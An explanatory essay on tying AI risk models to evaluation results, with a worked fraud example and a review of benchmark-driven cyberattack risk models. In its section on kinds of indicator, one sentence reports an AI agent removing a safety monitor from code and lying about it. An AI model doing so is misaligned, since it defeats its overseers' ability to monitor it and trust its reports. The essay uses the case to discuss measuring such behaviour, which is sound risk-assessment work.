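# Linking AI risk models to evaluation results and risk indicators

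## Risk models, indicators and the link between them

An AI risk model is a structured account of how an AI system could lead to harm. It starts from a hazard, which is the source of the danger (such as a language model that can write convincing scam messages), ends at a harm (such as lost savings), and sets out the events that would have to happen in between. Some risk models only describe these events, while others also give each event a probability and use it to estimate, for example, the damage to expect in a year.

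AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers score AI models on tests of hacking or biology, count incidents, and track who uses the models and for what. Any measurement that gives information about an event in a risk model is an indicator. Linking an indicator to a risk model means specifying in writing how it bears on a given event, so that a new result changes the estimate of risk. Without this link, nobody can tell from the measurements whether the risk has doubled or stayed the same.

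### From hazard to harm

Most of the vocabulary comes from older industries, above all nuclear power. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, apply it to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They define risk modelling as scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, together with risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. A pathway is one route through a risk model. Each event or condition along it is a step, or a node if the model is drawn as a diagram. A step can be true or false (the bank blocks the transfer) or take a value (the number of messages sent). They say a well-formed scenario also names the conditions that must already hold and the barriers that might stop the sequence.

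*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often someone starts a sequence of steps toward harm, the probability that the sequence is completed, and the harm that results. For deliberate misuse, it splits frequency into the number of people trying and the number of attempts each makes per year. AI can raise any of these quantities. The increase is called uplift, or how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other tools available. Estimating uplift requires a baseline, which is the risk with little or no AI.

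One way to arrange the steps is a fault tree, which works backwards from an unwanted event at the top. The analyst asks what could directly cause the event, asks the same about each cause, and joins the answers with AND gates (all of these must happen) and OR gates (any one is enough). If two failures are independent and each has a 10% chance, the probability of the event above them is 1% with an AND gate and 19% with an OR gate. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree whose top event is an AI-driven disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. One branch requires both convincing synthetic media and a failure of human reviewers to spot it. The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the top event. Preventing any one failure in a set stops that set from causing the event.

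An event tree runs forward from a single initiating event, through yes-or-no branches, to a range of endings. Touzet and colleagues start theirs with the public release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can devise sophisticated phishing schemes (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The branches depend on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences catch the new method, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The endings range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure, and multiplying the probabilities along the path to an ending gives its chance of happening. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, identifies the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale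 use of both kinds of tree.

Bayesian networks handle cases where one underlying fact affects several steps at once better than trees do. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which an arrow runs from each node to the nodes that depend on it, and every node has a table of its probabilities for each state of the nodes it depends on. When an analyst observes one node, the network updates the probabilities of the others. The tables can be hard to fill in. A yes-or-no node that depends on five other yes-or-no nodes needs 32 probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from specialists among the method's main limits. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they need extensions to model a contest in which attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other.

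Touzet and colleagues favor quantifying risk models, mainly because numbers let people compare risks and see which step AI changes most. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can be publicly proved wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and none appears, people will revise the model, whereas a prediction that damages will rise "significantly" is hard to refute. However, Touzet and colleagues also warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise-looking ones. Workshop participants doubted that very detailed risk models were worth building on sparse data, since the detail can suggest an accuracy that the inputs lack. Most inputs come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists, and few come from historical records.

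Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five mix probabilistic estimates with fixed pass-or-fail requirements. Nuclear regulators require a plant to show that it can withstand a set list of severe accidents, however improbable, and operators also estimate the probability of thousands of other accident sequences. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, keeps probabilities out of certification on the grounds that nobody can verify them, and accepts only observations, measurements and tests. Touzet and colleagues want a similar mix for AI, with guarantees against the worst outcomes. They concede that such guarantees are not possible for current AI, because developers train these systems on data and have no blueprint of their internal logic. Until that changes, AI safety has to rely more on estimates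 than nuclear safety does.

### Thresholds without estimates

Most leading AI developers take a simpler approach, in which they name a capability that would worry them, test for it, and promise safeguards if the tests find it. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not ready. Its main example is a model that could coach a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. A company with such a model would have to make sure that determined users could not extract the advice, and store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them.

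Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and describes the principle as conditional, or "if-then". Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers twelve such policies and finds that nine include capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger set safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its framework, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra is the first model OpenAI has put at that level, which requires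 stronger safeguards.

Risk models often stand behind the thresholds. Google DeepMind, in the wording that METR quotes, sets its levels by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and working out the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. The pathway shapes the threshold when the company writes it. When a test result arrives later, though, the company only has to decide whether the model has crossed the line. The if-then form does not require anyone to raise or lower the probability of an attack, or to say how many people it would hurt. Jackson and colleagues make a related complaint about phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which identify the right worry and leave regulators without a quantity to enforce. (A risk threshold, by contrast, would cap the likelihood and severity of the harm itself.)

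There are decent reasons for the simpler practice. Karnofsky points out that people who expect a dangerous capability next year and people who expect it never can make the same conditional promise, since it commits the second group to little more than some testing. The simpler practice also avoids a measurement that nobody can make directly. Ideally, researchers studying his example would recruit people without expertise, give some of them the AI model, and see who managed to produce and release a weapon. They cannot do that, but they can run laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins, or have a human expert play the part of a future AI over chat to learn where advice helps most. As of 2024, they usually relied on even simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology.

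Such tests are deliberately easier than the tasks that would demonstrate the capability of concern. A model that does badly on them is therefore unlikely to manage the harder tasks, provided that the testers made a serious effort to get its best performance, while a model that does well may or may not manage them. Karnofsky proposes dealing with this uncertainty through a buffer, in which the developer brings in safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present. This is reasonable, but once every new model passes the easy test, another pass gives almost no information about how far the risk has grown.

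### The four parts of an explicit link

An explicit link between a risk model and an indicator is a published link with four parts:

- the step, meaning the particular event or condition on a pathway that the evidence concerns;
- the indicator, meaning the thing that someone measures;
- the mapping, meaning the rule that turns a value of the indicator into a value for the step;
- the update rule, which states what a new result changes in the risk model.

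The link between a risk model and an indicator is easy to leave vague. A hacking benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is clearly related to cyberattacks, but an attack has many stages, and a high score may be relevant to only one of them. Jackson and colleagues therefore ask for benchmarks built for specific risk scenarios, whereas current ones usually cover a whole domain.

Developers and researchers already have many indicators. Some are key risk indicators, which are chosen in advance as proxies for the level of a risk and often paired with a threshold. Murray and colleagues use benchmark scores as key risk indicators. They want to be able to say, for example, that above a certain score, one can be 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed a billion dollars.

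Mapping evaluation results to risk is the hard part, and Touzet and colleagues list "validated mappings from lab capability evaluations to real-world risk" as work still to do. Their underlying point is that a capability score is an input to a risk model and never its output, because the score counts questions answered and the output has to measure harm and likelihood. Jackson and colleagues explain that the conversion is difficult because testers design evaluations to be reproducible and comparable between AI models under controlled conditions, while a risk model needs numbers that reflect adaptive opponents and uneven defences. A mapping can be as coarse as a written rule that moves a step in the risk model from "unlikely" to "likely" at a given score, but a general remark that the score is concerning does not count as one.

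An update rule has to specify whether a new result replaces the previous one or adds to it, and which estimates someone must then recompute. It should also specify when to revise the risk model. The workshop participants reached no consensus on how often to do this, but they generally preferred revising in response to specific events rather than only on a fixed schedule. The events were the release of a much more capable model, a newly documented attack campaign, a new evaluation, or the failure of a core assumption.

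### A fraud in three steps

A hypothetical fraud, in which a scammer uses an AI model to swindle strangers by text message, shows how the parts work together. In step 1, the opening message gets past the spam filter. In step 2, the model keeps up a conversation that convinces the victim to pay. In step 3, the bank lets the payment through. Steps 1 and 3 each succeed half the time. Step 2 succeeds 60% of the time if the model is capable of sustained deception and 10% of the time if it is not. Before any testing, analysts estimate a 20% chance that the model is capable, which is called the prior.

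With no test result, the calculation for 100 attempts a year is:

- chance that step 2 succeeds: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20
- chance that the whole chain succeeds: 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.05
- expected successes: 100 × 0.05 = 5.0

Now the developer runs an evaluation. A capable model passes it 90% of the time. A model that is not capable still passes 30% of the time, perhaps because the test conversations are easier than real ones with wary strangers. Bayes' rule converts the result into a revised belief. Writing P for probability and a vertical bar for "given", it reads:

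P(capable | pass) = P(pass | capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(pass)

In words: of all the ways in which a pass could come about, what share involves a capable model? After a pass:

- chance of a pass: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42
- chance that the model is capable, given the pass: 0.18 ÷ 0.42 = 0.429
- chance that step 2 succeeds: 0.429 × 0.6 + 0.571 × 0.1 = 0.257 + 0.057 = 0.314
- chance that the whole chain succeeds: 0.5 × 0.314 × 0.5 = 0.079
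- expected successes: 100 × 0.079 = 7.9

After a fail:

- chance of a fail: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.02 + 0.56 = 0.58
- chance that the model is capable, given the fail: 0.02 ÷ 0.58 = 0.034
- chance that step 2 succeeds: 0.034 × 0.6 + 0.966 × 0.1 = 0.020 + 0.097 = 0.117
- chance that the whole chain succeeds: 0.5 × 0.117 × 0.5 = 0.029
- expected successes: 100 × 0.029 = 2.9

Here the step is the conversation, and the indicator is the pass or fail result. The mapping gives that step a 31% chance of success after a pass and 12% after a fail. The update rule is to revise the prior using Bayes' rule and then recompute the chain.

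A fail is stronger evidence than a pass. A model is three times as likely to pass if it is capable (0.9 against 0.3), but seven times as likely to fail if it is not (0.7 against 0.1). These figures illustrate Karnofsky's one-way inference. Even a test that settled whether the model was capable could only move the estimate to 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15 successes if it was, or to 2.5 if it was not. The spam filter and the bank keep the estimate within that range. An if-then policy with its threshold at this evaluation would respond to a pass in the same way whether fraudsters made 100 attempts a year or 10,000, although the extra successes would number about 3 in the first case and nearly 300 in the second.

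The example's weakest assumption is that the steps are independent. Suppose that a capable model also writes openings that slip past spam filters, so that step 1 succeeds 80% of the time with a capable model and 42.5% of the time otherwise. Step 1 still succeeds half the time on average (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.425 = 0.5), but the expected successes before any test rise from 5.0 to 100 × (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.425 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 6.5. After a pass, the same sum with 0.429 and 0.571 in place of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 11.5, compared with 7.9 when the steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified, since abilities tend to rise together. For example, a model that helps with writing malware probably also helps with hiding it. Touzet and colleagues raise a similar worry about repeated attempts. Attackers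 learn from their failures, so a calculation that gives every attempt the same chance of success will come out too low.

### Kinds of indicator

The evaluation in the fraud example measures capability, but other things are also worth measuring. Four kinds of indicator provide inputs to different parts of a risk model.

| Kind | What it measures | Example for the fraud chain | Part of the estimate it informs |
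|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do when testers try to get its best | Pass or fail on the deception test | Chance that a step succeeds |
| Propensity | What the model tends to do in ordinary use | Share of disguised scam requests that it carries out | Chance that the model helps at all |
| Exposure | How much opportunity for harm exists | Number of accounts using the model to message strangers | Number of attempts |
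| Outcome | What has already happened | Reported losses from AI-run scams | Harm per success, and a check on the total |

A model's capability and propensity can differ completely. A model might be able to run the whole conversation but refuse nearly every request to do so. The fraud chain then needs another step for whether the model cooperates, which the deception test doesn't measure. Propensity matters even more when the danger comes from the system's own conduct. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Counting such cases per thousand tasks would provide a propensity indicator, which a single anecdote does not. For exposure, Jackson and colleagues point to threat intelligence reports and logs of how threat actors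 use models.

Indicators also differ in timing. A leading indicator, such as a test score, changes before the harm occurs. A lagging indicator, such as the year's fraud losses, changes only afterwards. The label depends on the harm in question. For example, payments that banks block are a lagging indicator of attempted fraud but a leading indicator of successful fraud. Capability, propensity and exposure measures usually lead, and outcome measures usually lag.

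Indicators that give very early warning tend not to be closely tied to any particular harm. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers share limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower values for better prediction. The Vanguard USA reports his figures on a logarithmic scale, with GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. He associates values below 0.8 with what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and expects more of them between about 0.68 and 0.7. Perplexity could be useful as an early warning of general ability. Pachocki himself lists drawbacks, including that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks and that letting a model reason at length before answering raises its abilities without lowering the figure. The proposal has an indicator and a limit, but it lacks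 a step in a risk model and a mapping from the indicator to that step, so a developer who crossed the limit would still have no estimate of the harm to expect.

Outcome indicators are the closest to the harm, but for the worst harms there is nothing yet to count. Jackson and colleagues observe that insurers can check a flood model against flood records, whereas the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, there is little data on whether AI played a part, because the common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record it.

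## Cyberattack models driven by benchmark scores

Records of cyberattacks rarely show whether AI played a part, so SaferAI has tried to estimate AI's effect from test scores and expert judgement. It began in March 2025 with a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The study describes a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware (malicious software) on its systems, and then steals data or money. It estimates only the chance of the middle step, in which a group whose phishing has worked creates and deploys its malware. Professional forecasters had earlier put that chance at 25% without AI.

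The indicator was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking contests. Solvers must find a short piece of text hidden in each puzzle, for example by breaking a cipher or exploiting a flaw in a program. Cybench also lists how long the fastest human team took, which lets researchers rank the puzzles by difficulty. The pilot used five puzzles, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. To create the mapping, cybersecurity experts estimated, for each of the five, how likely the group would be to succeed if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve.

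The experts met online for two hours in two separate groups. For each puzzle, they had 15 minutes to read about it, enter an estimate, discuss the estimate with their group and revise it. Seven stayed to the end, and Murray and colleagues later dropped the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. They concluded that the AI models of the time raised the attacking group's chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

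The individual answers for the hardest puzzle were split, which that range does not show. Three experts in one group gave 70%, 70% and 75%, while two in the other group both gave 38%. The average is 58%, which is 12 points from the nearest individual answer. The experts with higher estimates reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The more cautious experts argued that contest puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real malware has to cope with many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. Since the experts saw only their own group's estimates, the five answers may amount to little more than two opinions.

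The wording of the question also caused trouble. Participants wanted to know what defences the company had, how long the criminals could take, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues concluded that more hacking puzzles would not help, and that researchers need tests that look more like the step in the risk model.

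### Nine attack scenarios

Later in 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues extended the method from one step of an attack to whole attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine risk models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method of attack. They graded attackers on a scale from the research institute RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000) to OC5 (the top cyber units of leading states). The last column of the table shows whether AI of late 2025 raised or lowered their estimate of annual damage, compared with the baseline without AI.

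| Attacker | Target | Attack | Estimated damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing, then altering an invoice | Higher (largest rise) |
| OC2 | Organisations with valuable data | Logging in with bought passwords, then extortion | Higher |
| OC2 | Small and medium firms | Phishing to steal logins and resell them | Higher |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Flooding online services with traffic | Higher |
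| OC3 | Small firm | Ransomware | Higher |
| OC3 | Large firm | Ransomware | Lower |
| OC4 | Regional electricity utility | Sabotage | Higher |
| OC4 | Large multi-state utility | Sabotage | Higher |
| OC5 | Defence contractor | Malware that rewrites itself, to steal designs | Lower |

Murray and colleagues preferred attacks that had been common, and they kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers a noticeable advantage. The nine scenarios are therefore a poor sample of cybercrime as a whole, which makes a rise in seven of them less surprising.

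Every model uses the multiplication that Murray and colleagues set out in their general method, with harm measured in dollars:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attempt

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the team split it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as initial access (getting in) and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others). The team included a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack, and treated scouting for targets as certain to succeed where the attack could not begin without it. Each step either succeeds or fails, and the attacker has to succeed at every one. An attacker may move between machines many times during one attack, but the experts give a single probability for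 all the moves together. This greatly reduces the number of questions they have to answer but makes each one harder.

The team published one baseline in full, for ransomware against a firm with 75 to 250 employees. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. In this scenario, ten criminal groups of about ten people each make 200 attempts a year. They get in through a flaw in a public website or web application, copy the firm's data and then encrypt it. The steps together have a 6.4% chance of success. A successful attack costs the firm about $0.8 million, mostly in recovery costs, since only around 30% of victims pay the ransom. The total is:

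10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

As a check, they calculated what all ransomware criminals would earn in total if each took in as much as the people in these ten groups. The result was about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million in ransoms that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted for 2024. So the baseline is of the right order of magnitude, at least for ransoms, which make up about a fifth of the damage in the model.

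### From a benchmark score to an estimate

To add AI to the model, the team needed an indicator for each input to the formula. They reviewed 24 cybersecurity benchmarks, looking for ones that current models had not yet solved, that resembled real attacks, and whose tasks they could rank by difficulty. They chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real security flaws that outsiders reported to companies for a reward, and the best AI system in its published results had solved 12.5% of the tasks.

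The team then linked each input to one of the two benchmarks. One strong link is to BountyBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in public-facing software, the first step of the ransomware attack. Other links are weaker. The team linked the chance that a victim pays to Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles, and better encryption might give the attackers more leverage. For lateral movement, they acknowledged that neither benchmark is an ideal fit and chose Cybench because a few of its tasks involve several servers.

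To map AI ability to the model's inputs, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each input and each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They discussed their reasons in a workshop run by superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), then gave a second round of estimates. The ransomware scenario has ten uncertain inputs, and the experts considered five levels of ability on each benchmark, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round. The team lacked the resources to do this for all nine scenarios. For the other eight, and for the ransomware scenario as a comparison, it had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the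 results for implausible values.

The next table shows the small-firm ransomware scenario. The estimates with AI come from the simulated experts, and each figure is the most likely value for that step, assuming the attackers succeeded at every earlier step.

| Step | Indicator | No AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | BountyBench | 60% | 66% | 77% |
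| Execution (running malicious code) | BountyBench | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | BountyBench | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | None | 85% | 81% | 81% |
| Lateral movement | Cybench | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collection (gathering data) | None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Command and control (directing the malware remotely) | None | 90% | 93% | 93% |
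| Exfiltration (copying data out) | None | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Impact (encrypting files) | Cybench | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Lateral movement shows how a score turns into an estimate. The baseline of 65% reflects the fact that small firms often put all their machines on one open network, so that an intruder with an administrator's password can go almost anywhere. It isn't higher because some firms keep isolated backups and some security software notices the intruder. The calculation with AI then runs as follows:

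1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, or about 20 tasks.
2. Murray and colleagues assume that it would have failed the five tasks that Anthropic did not run, which makes 20 out of 42.
3. They treat the model as if it had solved exactly the 20 easiest tasks. The hardest of those took the best human team 45 minutes.
4. The simulated experts gave estimates for only ten of the 42 tasks, so the team picks the hardest of the ten that falls within this limit. It is a 43-minute task called Labyrinth Linguist.
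5. For a model that can solve Labyrinth Linguist, the most likely chance of successful lateral movement is 70%, with a 90% range from 45% to 86%.

If nothing else changes, this raises the whole attack's chance of success from 6.4% to 6.9%, and the annual damage from $102 million to about $110 million. For a model that solves the hardest Cybench task in the set, the step's chance of success rises to 71% and the annual damage to about $112 million.

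This example has all four parts of an explicit link. The step is lateral movement, the indicator is the hardest Cybench task the model can solve, and the mapping is the experts' estimates. The update rule is to replace the old task with the new one and recompute the Bayesian network.

However, the estimate for this step differs by only one percentage point between solving half of Cybench and solving nearly all of it. Even the earlier rise from 65% to 70% may not be due to AI. In the same table, exfiltration rises from 85% to 91%, although the team skipped inputs with a baseline of 85% or higher and so never estimated AI's effect on it. That rise probably comes from fitting smooth curves to the experts' ranges, and the same could be true of the five-point rise at lateral movement.

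The conversion from scores to tasks is also rough. The human experts considered only five Cybench tasks, which rank 3rd, 11th, 24th, 34th and 38th in difficulty, so a model that solves the 11 easiest tasks gets the same estimate as one that solves the 23 easiest. For BountyBench, the team adds up the difficulty ranks of the solved tasks and finds the run of easiest tasks with about the same sum. OpenAI's Codex CLI had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the risk model treats Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The team then used the human experts' estimates for a task called librechat because it ranks 13th, but their own list puts the librechat task that the experts saw in 16th place. If the list is right, the human estimates for current AI should have used the next easier task that the experts saw,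 which ranks 3rd.

The last stage combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values from the experts' ranges, multiplies them through the formula and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible annual damages, from which the team can read off an average or a worst case. Each draw takes all its values from one expert, so that someone who is pessimistic about every step stays pessimistic about the total. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average follows from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

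average = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

The average is 18 groups when the lowest value is 4, the most likely value is 12 and the highest value is 58. A long upper tail raises the average even when the most likely value doesn't change.

### What the nine models estimated

The models estimate higher damage with late-2025 AI than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and still higher damage if AI solves both benchmarks. Damage from amateur phishing rises most with late-2025 AI, because the simulated experts judged that existing models could already write personalised emails and research their targets. The input that contributes most varies across the nine scenarios, but it is never the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts attributed this to the attackers' limited infrastructure and fear of attracting police attention.

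The two falls, for ransomware against large firms and for state espionage, are less informative than the seven rises. The simulated experts said that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. In the example above, cutting the highest value from 58 groups to 20 lowers the average from 18 to 12, even though the most likely value stays the same. Murray and colleagues think both effects contributed. The narrower, more symmetrical ranges would also lower the estimates in the other seven scenarios wherever the baseline had a long tail.

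The simulated experts can be compared with people only in the small-firm ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in damage was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. Simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, even though they were told that the model could also solve all the easier tasks. Eight of the nine scenarios use only simulated estimates of uplift, so the overall results may be too low.

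The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of criminals has no such limit. The simulated experts' estimates show the same pattern. For late-2025 AI, their 90% range for lateral movement runs from 45% to 86%, less than a factor of two, while their range for the number of criminal groups runs from about 4 to 58.

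Some individual answers were also odd. One human expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline without AI, and another expert gave the same number for every level of ability on one input. The team also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts and averaged 0.38, so some of them were probably overconfident.

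The estimated damage rises more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. BountyBench may simply be harder, or experts may learn more from it because the vulnerabilities it tests come from real software. If experts do learn more from it, the next evaluation should look more like BountyBench.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and offer the results as a demonstration for others to criticise. They think the models are already good enough for relative questions, such as which step defenders should strengthen first. That seems right for the BountyBench steps but doubtful for lateral movement, where the effect of AI is about as large as the artefacts of the method.

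### Asking about steps or asking about damage

A simpler method is to skip the steps, show experts everything known about a new AI model, including how it behaves outside benchmarks, and ask how much damage they expect it to cause in a year. The argument for this is that cyber damage depends on how people react, which a fixed multiplication leaves out. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses mount, firms will spend more on defence, the easy targets will run out and governments may intervene. Defenders can also use the same AI to repair their own software. Experts can account for these reactions when they estimate total damage, but not when they estimate the chance of one step, given one puzzle.

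Another objection is that agreement on the steps can hide disagreement with the formula, which the organisers chose. Experts may find it easier to agree on each step than on the total, but if they agree on the steps and would still disagree on the total, they disagree with the formula.

Dividing an attack into steps gives experts narrower questions, which are easier to answer and make it more likely that everyone has the same attack in mind. For example, it is easier to judge whether an intruder can move between machines than to judge the worldwide damage from a new AI model. Steps also show where the risk comes from. If two experts disagree about initial access, someone can design a test of it, whereas a disagreement about the total risk does not show what to investigate. A mapping from benchmark scores also covers AI models that do not exist yet. If analysts asked for the total risk directly,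 they would have to reconvene the experts for every new model.

The objection about reactions is strongest on the defenders' side, because the nine models hold defences fixed, on the assumption that attackers adopt AI faster. The published numbers for the small-firm scenario allow a partial test. Using the estimates for AI that solves the benchmarks in the five steps that have an indicator, and the baseline values in the other four, raises the attackers' overall chance of success from 6.4% to about 13%. This is rough, because the most likely values of several steps do not multiply exactly into the most likely total. If defenders also cut the attackers' chance by a tenth at each of the nine steps, the overall chance falls to about 5%, below the baseline without AI. A modest improvement in defence would therefore cancel the whole estimated effect, and the formula does not predict whether this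 will happen.

The objection is weaker for attackers, because the human experts did consider attackers' reactions when estimating the number of criminal groups and attempts. Some argued that the main barrier to entry is commercial rather than technical, since the ransomware gang LockBit asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, which AI does not supply. Others thought groups might avoid attacking more often because doing so would attract attention. But the experts considered these reactions without seeing what profits the model implied, so its inputs may be inconsistent with each other.

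The claim that narrow questions bring experts into agreement has weak support. The pilot asked a very narrow question, and the answers still split into 38% and 70% or more. The experts disagreed about whether a contest puzzle is informative about real malware, and splitting the attack into more steps does not settle that. It may even widen the disagreement, since an optimist and a pessimist who differ by a factor of 1.2 at each of nine steps differ by a factor of about five on the whole attack. The method does keep this disagreement visible in the final spread by drawing all the values from one expert at a time. The spread does not show disagreement with the formula itself, because every expert's answers go through the same formula.

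Asking experts directly is probably the better way to estimate the total, mainly because of defence, but only the stepwise model can show what a new test result changes. Analysts could put both the direct and the stepwise questions to the same experts and treat a large gap between the resulting estimates as a sign that the formula has left something out. There is too little data on AI's role in real attacks to say which method is more accurate.

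The independence problem from the fraud example also affects the formula's other inputs, such as the number of attempts. Suppose that five of the ten ransomware groups are skilled, make 300 attempts a year and succeed 9.6% of the time, while the other five make 100 attempts and succeed 3.2% of the time. The averages are still 200 attempts and 6.4%, so the formula still gives 128 successful attacks a year, but the true figure is 160. If AI helps the busiest groups most, the error grows. Analysts could estimate how the inputs are correlated, but they would have to ask the experts for more numbers.

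Finally, the nine models assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because its weights are public. Murray and colleagues justify this by pointing to reports that people still bypass the safeguards of leading models. They suggest adding a probability that the attacker obtains such access. Without it, better safeguards cannot lower the risk estimate, so a developer cannot use these models to measure how much its safeguards reduce risk.

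### Once AI solves every task

Cybench scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%, the figure used above, later that year. The nine models' figures for "current" AI date from that point, about a year ago. Since OpenAI has placed Astra at its "Critical" cybersecurity level, the top level of the mapping is probably now a more realistic guide to the strongest models than those figures.

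At that level, the mapping's most likely estimate is about 18 criminal groups attacking small firms, compared with 10 without AI. With the chance of success also rising to about 13%, there would be between three and four times as many successful attacks a year, not counting any change in how often each group attacks or how much damage it does. These are the lower, simulated estimates. For the malware step in the pilot, the equivalent figure is the 40% to 65% that sharply divided the experts.

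The mapping stops at the hardest Cybench task that the experts considered, which is 38th out of 42. Any model that solves this task gets the same estimate, however much more it can do. The team had looked for unsolved benchmarks so that the mapping would cover models more capable than those of its day, but it will stop being useful when AI catches up. The team could then choose a harder benchmark, but the experts would have to estimate every input again, because the old mapping can't be used to interpret scores on the new benchmark.

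Cyber ranges would reduce the need for some of those estimates. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an AI agent has to carry out an attack from beginning to end, and the UK AI Security Institute uses one with 32 steps. Over that many steps, small errors in the estimated success rate for each step produce a large error in the estimated completion rate. If the steps are independent, an agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete all 32 in 19% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 98% of the time will do so in 52%. Few experts could tell those two agents apart by looking at puzzles, but the range measures the completion rate directly, including any advantage the agent carries from one step to the next.

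In the ransomware formula, such a completion rate could replace the product of the nine step probabilities. Someone would still have to judge how closely the simulated network resembles a small firm's, because the result holds only for the defences installed in the simulation. Experts would also still have to estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which were the inputs they disagreed on most.

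## A Bayesian network for AI-assisted phishing

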